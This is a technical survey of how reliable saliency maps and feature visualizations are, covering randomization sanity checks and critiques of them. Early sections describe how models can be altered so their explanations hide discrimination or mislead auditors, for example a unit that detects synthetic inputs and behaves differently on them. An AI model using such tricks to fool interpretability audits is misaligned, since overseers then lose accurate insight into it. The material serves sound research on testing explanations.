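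Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 for income. The gradient map, $(0.9, 0.1)$, shows the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add any multiple of $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ without changing any applicant's score. With a multiple of 1,000, the map for gender, income and taxes becomes $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, which makes gender look irrelevant.

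For a woman with an income of 1, gradient times input is −0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. The values for income and taxes add up to 0.1, exactly what income contributed before. The new map accurately shows how the score would respond if income and taxes varied independently, which they never do. An auditor who added up the values of related features would discover the trick.

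Anders and colleagues proved a general result for gradient maps. If the data vary in only $d$ of $D$ possible directions and map values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, then for any target map there is another model that gives the same output on all the data and whose map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. For images with 150,528 pixel values that vary in 1,500 directions, the limit is about 0.01. They also trained altered networks on three small image collections, using a map in the shape of the number 42 as the target. The networks' maps closely resembled the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network could produce misleading maps with gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

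As a defense, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the map that lies along the directions in which the data vary. For the loan models, this gives about $(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)$ both before and after the manipulation. For images, they must first estimate those directions from similar training images or with a second network. The second approach took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they describe doing it for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

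Maps can also differ without anyone intending it. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers that measure the distance between examples in different ways. It warns that classifiers with similar performance may not have interchangeable explanations, and recommends reporting the distance measure along with the model.

### Feature visualizations

A feature visualization is a synthetic picture that an optimization program adjusts to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The dumbbell with an arm attached was such a picture. A feature visualization is supposed to show what a unit responds to in general, whereas a saliency map explains one answer.

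In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann, Been Kim and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations, pictures optimized to activate a unit, have nothing to do with the units' normal behavior. They added a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. When the input is a photograph, the altered unit copies a unit that responds to feathers. Otherwise it copies one that responds to donuts. The optimization never starts from a photograph, so it produces a donut, even though the unit responds only to feathers in real images. The researchers did this for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

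A second trick needs no detector. Synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that activate only at that higher level. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

They also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" shows how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from the visualization resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in later layers. The visualizations were therefore a poor guide to how this network processes photographs.

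Even a perfect feature visualization shows only which input activates a unit most, which reveals little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, if nothing else is known about a network, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it or for audits by outsiders.

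### Running the shift test

A user who has the model's weights can repeat the shift test on any image:

1. Add the same constant to every pixel value. A convolutional layer has only one bias for each feature map, so it cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image.
2. For each first-layer unit or feature map, multiply the constant by the sum of the weights and subtract the result from the bias. If the layer surrounds the image with zeros, replace those zeros with the constant.
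3. Check that the logits match the original ones, apart from rounding errors.
4. Compute both maps with the same settings. For SmoothGrad, use the same random noise.
5. If the maps differ and the method has a baseline, add the constant to the baseline and compare them again.

If the maps agree after the last step, the software's baseline depends on how the image is encoded, and the user should choose a baseline by how it looks rather than by its numerical value. If the method has no baseline and the maps differ, part of the explanation comes from the encoding.

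Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend a quicker check that does not require changing the model. They suggest computing the map with and without multiplying by the input (or by the input's difference from the baseline). Comparing the two maps shows any outlines that the multiplication has copied from the picture.

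## Testing whether a map depends on the trained weights and labels

The shift test keeps the model's behavior the same and requires the map to stay the same too. Adebayo and colleagues instead destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and in another they trained a network on shuffled labels.

### Randomizing the weights

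The main version of the weight test, called cascading randomization, starts at the output and works down:

1. Compute the saliency maps of some test images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, as if training had never happened.
3. Compute the maps of the same images again and measure how similar they are to the original ones.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

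Because Inception v3 has so many layers, Adebayo and colleagues randomized it in 17 blocks. They randomized the biases and the normalization variables as well as the weights, drawing the values from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results. Randomizing the output weights, the first step, is enough to ruin the classifier because it connects features to classes at random.

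In another version of the test, the researchers randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to show which layers a map depends on. Besides Inception v3 on ImageNet, they tested two smaller networks, one with convolutions and one without. They trained these on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes.

They scaled every map to run from −1 to 1 and measured similarity in four ways:

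- Spearman rank correlation without signs compares the order of the pixels by absolute value. It is high if the same pixels matter most, whether they raise or lower the score.
- Spearman rank correlation with signs puts the most positive pixels at one end and the most negative at the other.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
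- The HOG similarity records the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels and correlates the records. HOG stands for "histogram of gradients", where a gradient is a change in brightness across the map.

Each measure equals 1 for identical maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

### Shuffling the labels

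For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of these labels correctly. The network had to memorize them, because an image's content no longer predicted its label. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels.

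Suppose a network is trained on CT scans whose diagnoses were assigned at random. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, its maps cannot be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced by the label test. The features that help a network memorize a picture might also help it classify the picture, so two accurate maps could look alike. This objection is reasonable, and it makes similar maps weaker evidence against a method in the label test than in the weight test, where no learned weights remain at the end.

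### Results by method

The results for randomized weights in this table come from all three datasets, and those for shuffled labels from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Randomized weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, SmoothGrad | Changes greatly | Changes greatly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object stays, signs scramble | Outline stays, signs change |
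| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradient maps and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone x-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were almost impossible to tell apart.

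"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports mixed results for integrated gradients and gradient times input. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible in both methods' maps after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have mistaken those from the randomized network for real explanations.

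Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also passed with qualifications. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps after randomization were among the most similar to the originals, together with those of guided backpropagation, so whether a method passes depends partly on the measure. Mucsányi and colleagues note that as the weights became random, SmoothGrad's maps came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

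*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reached a broader conclusion. Using 200 images per dataset, the researchers found that even the gradient map's ranking of pixels stayed remarkably consistent as they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3. The paper that replaced it reports correlations both with and without signs and counts the gradient map among the methods that pass.

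The result for guided backpropagation needs a correction. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the code behind Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were randomized. A reviewer of the 2018 paper had already noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked exactly like the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the two, should have been zero as well.

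A narrower version of the finding survives the correction. When Sixt and colleagues randomized only the last layer of VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map still did not change. The last layer turns features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector on three photographs, of a junco, corn and a wheaten terrier. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to randomization, produced the maps that most resembled the detector's output.

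They also multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which blackens everything except the edges, and computed saliency maps of the result. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full photograph, so most of what a viewer sees in such a map can come from the edges alone.

Two of the paper's reviewers thought the resemblance proved little. One pointed out that neural networks also process edges and shapes, so some resemblance is expected, and asked for a correlation between the edges and the maps. The other added that the remaining differences could reflect the model. They were right that the resemblance alone does not show that a map is unrelated to the model; the evidence for that comes from the randomization tests.

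Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared guided backpropagation maps more closely with the output of an edge detector. The detector subtracted each pixel's left-hand neighbor from it, so it marked every sharp change in brightness from left to right. The maps of a trained VGG-16 looked very similar at first glance, but they left out some patches of background that the detector marked, so something learned in training was affecting the maps.

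### How multiplication preserves the image

A linear model shows why the outline survives in some methods. If the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient map and the SmoothGrad map both equal $w$, whatever the image. Random weights turn these maps into white noise, so both methods pass the test. For integrated gradients, the gradient is $w$ at every point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the image, which gives

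$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i\, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$$

Adebayo and colleagues print this result with an extra factor of 1/2 because they put an additional $\alpha$ inside the integral. The extra factor violates completeness. With one feature, a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the output rises from 0 to 6, so the attribution must be 6, not 3. The error does not affect their argument, since halving every value leaves the picture and the ranking of pixels the same.

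With a baseline of zero, the map is the image multiplied by the weights. If the weights are random, the map is the image multiplied by noise, and a person can still recognize the image. Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network by multiplying each of a set of ImageNet photographs by two unrelated sets of random numbers and comparing the products. The image dominated both products, even when the random numbers varied widely.

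An image of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. Four pixels are black (0) and four are white (1). Suppose that in one network the gradients at the white pixels are $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ and in another they are $(2, -1, -2, 1)$. The gradients at the black pixels can be anything, because multiplying by zero removes them. The two maps are then

$$(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, -1, -2) \quad\text{and}\quad (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, -1, -2, 1)$$

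The rank correlation between the two maps is exactly 0 when the signs of the pixel values are kept. It rises to 0.78 when the signs are ignored, because both maps then rank all the white pixels above all the black ones. Integrated gradients and gradient times input showed the same pattern in the weight test.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the label test on MNIST with two versions of integrated gradients. The usual version still showed the digit's structure after training on random labels. The other version leaves out the multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline, and its maps looked random, with almost no structure. The surviving outline therefore came from the multiplication, not the gradients.

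Integrated gradients differs from guided backpropagation because its attributions do respond to the weights, as the scrambled signs show. Displaying only absolute values hides this response, so anyone using the method has good reason to look at a map that keeps the signs.

### Edges from an untrained convolution

Multiplication cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradient maps can show edges too. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional filter $w$, whose score is the sum of all its ReLU outputs:

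$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the filter's weighted sum at position $(i, j)$. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an evenly colored area, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge, some may switch, which changes the gradient.

The calculation is short for an image with one row of ten pixels. The first five have a brightness of 1 and the last five a brightness of 5. Let the filter have the weights $(1, 1, -1)$, chosen without any training, so that unit $i$ computes

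$$x_{i-1} + x_i - x_{i+1}$$

Each unit gets $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ in the dark part and $5 + 5 - 5 = 5$ in the bright part, so these units are on. Unit 5 sits at the edge and gets $1 + 1 - 5 = -3$, so it is off. Unit 6 gets $1 + 5 - 5 = 1$ and is on.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Pixel $i$ enters unit $i$ and unit $i+1$ with weight 1 and unit $i-1$ with weight −1, so its gradient is

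$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = a_i + a_{i+1} - a_{i-1}$$

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit at this position | on | on | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas, even though one is five times as bright as the other. It differs only at the three pixels around the edge. Guided backpropagation gives the same map here because the derivative arriving at every ReLU is 1, so there are no negative values to remove.

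If every weight changes sign, the filter becomes $(-1, -1, 1)$ and only unit 5 is on. The gradients at pixels 3 to 8 are then 0, −1, −1, 1, 0 and 0, which is the first map with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The two networks therefore have opposite weights, but their maps rank these pixels in the same order. With the weights $(1, 1, 1)$, however, all units are on and the gradient is 3 everywhere, so the map doesn't show the edge.

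Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but do not prove it. A reviewer objected that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so edges in its map may be correct. The objection holds for the example, where every number is the exact derivative of the score. But even an edge that is faithful to the network is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

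Convolutional networks with random weights can also extract useful features from images. In the earlier version of their study, Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a linear classifier, given the features of an untrained convolutional network, misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits. They suggest that the architecture alone captures much of the low-level structure of an image, and that many explanations mostly reflect this structure.

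### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input in a random convolutional network. The idea is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Hidden unit $i$ has weights $w_i$ and is on when $w_i \cdot x > 0$. The class score gives it the output weight $v_i$. The two maps are

$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} v_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

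Every weight vector in these sums points at least partly in the direction of the image, since otherwise its unit would be off. Guided backpropagation adds these vectors with positive factors only, so the sum can never point away from the image:

$$\text{guided} \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} \max(v_i, 0)\,(w_i \cdot x) \ge 0$$

If there are many random units, the parts of their weights perpendicular to $x$ cancel out, and a multiple of $x$ remains. In the ordinary gradient, about half of the output weights are negative, so the parts along $x$ also cancel, leaving noise.

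In a convolutional network, each filter sees only a small patch $y$ of the image. If the filter weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter's weights, counting zero whenever the filter is off, is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

This is a scaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation combines the copies from all positions, and this reproduces the image regardless of the class the map is supposed to explain.

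Patch size matters because smaller patches need fewer filters to recover. A patch of 3 by 3 color pixels has only 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to recover it with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, each connected to the whole photograph, produced only noise. Even 70,000 units, applied to a smaller version of the photograph, produced a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

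After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. This explains why maps from a trained network look like line drawings, while maps from a VGG-16 with random weights reproduce every detail of the photograph.

The maps still hardly depend on the class. Nie and colleagues found that in the trained VGG-16, backpropagating from any unit of the first fully connected layer produces almost the same picture. The rest of the network only determines how much each of these pictures contributes to the map.

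Several experiments support this account. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than guided backpropagation maps did. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. A network with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers gave nearly the same guided backpropagation map as the fully trained network. Randomizing just the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. The guided backpropagation map therefore reflects the early filters but not the layers that distinguish between classes.

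The theory also implies that the problem should disappear in a network without ReLUs, where guided backpropagation has nothing to alter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested such a network, EfficientDet-D0, which draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them. Guided backpropagation behaved like the ordinary gradient in this network, and its maps became noise when the weights were random.

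### Why later layers stop mattering

Other methods fail for a related reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of a class and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, working back one layer at a time. In one common version, a unit passes its share back in proportion to the positive contributions it received. Each step multiplies the list of shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues showed that as more of these matrices are multiplied together, the result depends less and less on which class the method started from.

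Take two units per layer and the same matrix at every layer:

$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one class puts all its relevance on the first unit, $(1, 0)$, and another puts it all on the second, $(0, 1)$. After one layer, the shares are $(0.667, 0.333)$ and $(0.333, 0.667)$. After five layers, they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the two classes have almost the same explanation even though they started with opposite ones.

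Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. The multiple doesn't matter, because software rescales the map before displaying it. Negative numbers can prevent this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(-1, 1)$, which are still at right angles. However many times it is applied, the two never come closer together.

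To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the class scores at the end of the network with two random lists of numbers and traced both back to the image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods that alter the backward pass eventually turned the two lists in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The main exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which in these networks amounts to gradient times input. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad avoid the problem because they use ordinary gradients.

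They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. The converging methods gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the explanation. It separates positive and negative relevance but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

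PatternAttribution also failed the weight test, despite passing the shift tests. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that its maps must converge and relied on measurements. The matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation either, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. For that method they cite the proof by Nie and colleagues.

They suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Without a ground truth, people can easily blame a strange map on the network. Most pictures in the standard collections also show only one kind of object, so people rarely notice that the map for another class would look the same.

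*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both groups of methods. According to the paper, all these methods drop negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the map closer to the activations of each layer and finally to the image. Randomizing the weights does not disturb this process, though deleting weights might.

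To test whether the later layers can affect such a map, they deleted nearly all the connections in those layers of VGG-16, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, so the later layers can affect them. But randomizing the same layers had left the maps almost unchanged, so the maps still depend little on what those layers learned in training.

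Zheng and colleagues take a more favorable view of what the maps show. For a photograph of a bird, the map from a random network kept the leaves and branches, while the map from the trained network dropped them and kept the bird's edges. They interpret the map as a picture of the information that passes through the network rather than as a score for each pixel. Such a picture may be useful for studying a network, but it doesn't explain why the network labeled the bird "junco" and not "robin".

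### Which uses a failure rules out

According to Adebayo and colleagues, a method that fails a test is unsuitable for debugging a model, finding unusual examples in the data, or explaining the relationship that the model learned between images and labels. The method might still provide information about the architecture, and they accept its use for tasks where that is enough.

Sixt and colleagues mention another possible exception, the earlier use of layer-wise relevance propagation to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Small local features may be enough to recognize the disease, and a scan does not contain competing objects, so a map that ignores the later layers might do little harm. But the researcher would have to know this in advance, because the map cannot show it.

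Passing both tests does not make a method trustworthy, since the gradient map passes them despite its problem with saturation. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper wrote that optimizing for the tests would not advance the field much.

Researchers nevertheless now commonly run these tests when they present a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, introduces a new kind of image classifier and reports that its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized all its blocks. Guided backpropagation remains the standard example of a method that fails the tests, and Sarpong and Commey list it as one in 2026.

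A method's result on one network may not hold for another. Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps of three object detectors by eye, giving higher scores to maps that changed more when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on an older detector called SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, where a checkerboard pattern persisted at every level of randomization. Integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same detectors. Neither method failed the label test, which the researchers ran on one version of SSD. The scores come from only 15 detections and a subjective checklist, so their exact values mean little, but they support the researchers' advice to repeat the weight test for every combination of network and method.

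## How the choices in a randomization test change its verdict

Anyone who runs the weight test has to choose a network, images, which layers to randomize, and how to measure the similarity between two maps. The critics below accept the idea behind the test, that an explanation should depend on the weights of the model it explains, but they dispute what a similarity score proves, because different choices can turn a failure into a pass.

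### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, wrote the first reply, *A Note About* (2018). It responded to the workshop version of the study, which took the absolute value of every attribution before computing rank correlations. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test for integrated gradients on 50 MNIST images.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and so get an attribution of zero with a black baseline. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated. For large maps, the rank correlation is then

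$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, although the other values are unrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly changed one choice at a time and got three different answers:

| Values compared | Pixels compared | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute | Nonzero in the image | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0 |

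They also explained why a similarity of 0.4 remains. When they multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.424 on the nonzero pixels. Brighter pixels tend to get larger values whatever the gradient is, so the image alone accounts for the remaining similarity.

The choice of display also affects the verdict. When positive and negative attributions were shown separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from one to the other as the weights became random. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the later maps were broken up. The total of the attributions also approached zero, but rescaling every map to full brightness hid this change.

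Excluding the black pixels makes the correlation a fairer measure of the gradients, but a person looking at the heatmap still sees the outline those pixels create.

The conference version of the study appeared a few months after the reply and added signed correlations. In it, Adebayo and colleagues warned that relying only on visual assessment can be misleading. Sundararajan and Taly similarly conceded that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers, and that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference between a trained network's map and a random network's map. They claimed only that the study had not shown the methods to be untrustworthy.

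Later authors have interpreted the same results differently. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and adds that some measures could distinguish maps that looked very similar. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing both tests.

### The task the network learned

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. Its map can then resemble the trained network's map even if both maps are correct. Most ImageNet photographs also show one centered object.

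They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the test uses. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task, they average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is zero, the choice of model has no effect on the map.

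For one task, they deleted the bottom half of roughly every second MNIST digit and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from that of a random network. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

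Yona and Greenfeld also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, the gradient map and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both pictures for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the gradient map.

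These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but their criterion is easy to meet. Suppose the two tasks with whole and half digits are equally common, and at some pixel the maps differ by 0 for the ordinary task and by 0.6 for the other. An intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3, so $\Lambda$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The method passes, although its map does not depend on training for the ordinary task, which may be the one the user cares about. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that this version of the test is too weak to distinguish between methods.

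Their results are also compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, who randomized only the last layer. This left the early filters unchanged, and guided backpropagation does reflect those filters.

The verdict also depends on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. On images, as in their label test, only the version of integrated gradients without the multiplication came to look random, but on text both versions did. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the attributions for those numbers to give the word one score. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's own pattern.

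Part of this contrast depends on the similarity measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they also computed rank correlations for the images, the scores for both versions of integrated gradients fell to about zero after the first step, much as they did on text.

### Similarity scores that reward noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) started from two tests whose results contradicted each other. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation did worse in the weight test than the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The researchers then blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each of 1,000 images, one region after another, and recorded how far the class probability fell. In this test, guided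 backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat those three methods.

They trace part of the gap to the similarity scores. SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by this one:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the term very small. Therefore, if the two maps are not negatively related, no explanation can be expected to do better in the weight test than random dots. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

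An edge detector shows how this could mislead a tester. Its output is the same for every network, so two of its maps have a correlation of 1. Now add fresh random noise with variance $v$ to each map, measured relative to the variance of the edges. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + v}$$

If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the edges, $v$ is 9 and the correlation is 0.1. The detector now appears to pass, although it still ignores the network. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the same effect may explain some of their good scores. Binder and colleagues therefore reject using the scores to rank methods that pass, but accept them as evidence of whether randomization changes a map at all.

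The scaling of the maps can also distort a comparison. Dividing a map by its largest value makes every other pixel depend on one outlier. If a single pixel changes to 10 in a map of 10,000 pixels that all equal 1, division by the maximum shrinks all the other values to 0.1. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead, which leaves the other values at about 0.995. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it ignores scale.

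### What survives in the lower layers

Binder and colleagues also question the order of randomization. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still contain what they learned. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta_R\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the part that is still trained and $\theta_R$ are the random weights above it. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake in the background, neither can $f$, whatever the random weights are. A faithful map should give the lake no importance both before and after randomization, so the two maps should look somewhat alike.

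The researchers tested this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 with five sets of random numbers. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation kept the outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers holding it, and still left out the water and grass.

Strongly activated regions also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a unit with random, bell-curve weights receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

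$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is about 9%. The proof covers a single unit, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples.

Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The map for the correct class hardly changed, which was the right result because the network's output had not changed much either.

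For these reasons, a good method's map may change only partly. But it should still change when the last layer is randomized, because the class scores are then meaningless. The random weights can also turn a region's positive contribution into a negative one, which a signed map should show. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the test misjudges methods most when it uses absolute values.

The blurring test isn't neutral either, as they acknowledge, because it feeds the network altered images. In a photograph of one object, blurring the object will usually lower the network's class score. A map that outlines the object can therefore do well on the test even if it would look the same for any class.

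### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways, which they had first proposed at a workshop in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth test first averages each network's maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and then computes the similarity $\rho$ of the two averages:

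$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the map of the $i$-th copy for the trained network, and $\hat{e}_i$ is the map of the same copy for the randomized network. The researchers recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little. They also randomized from the first layer upward, so that no trained features remained below the random ones.

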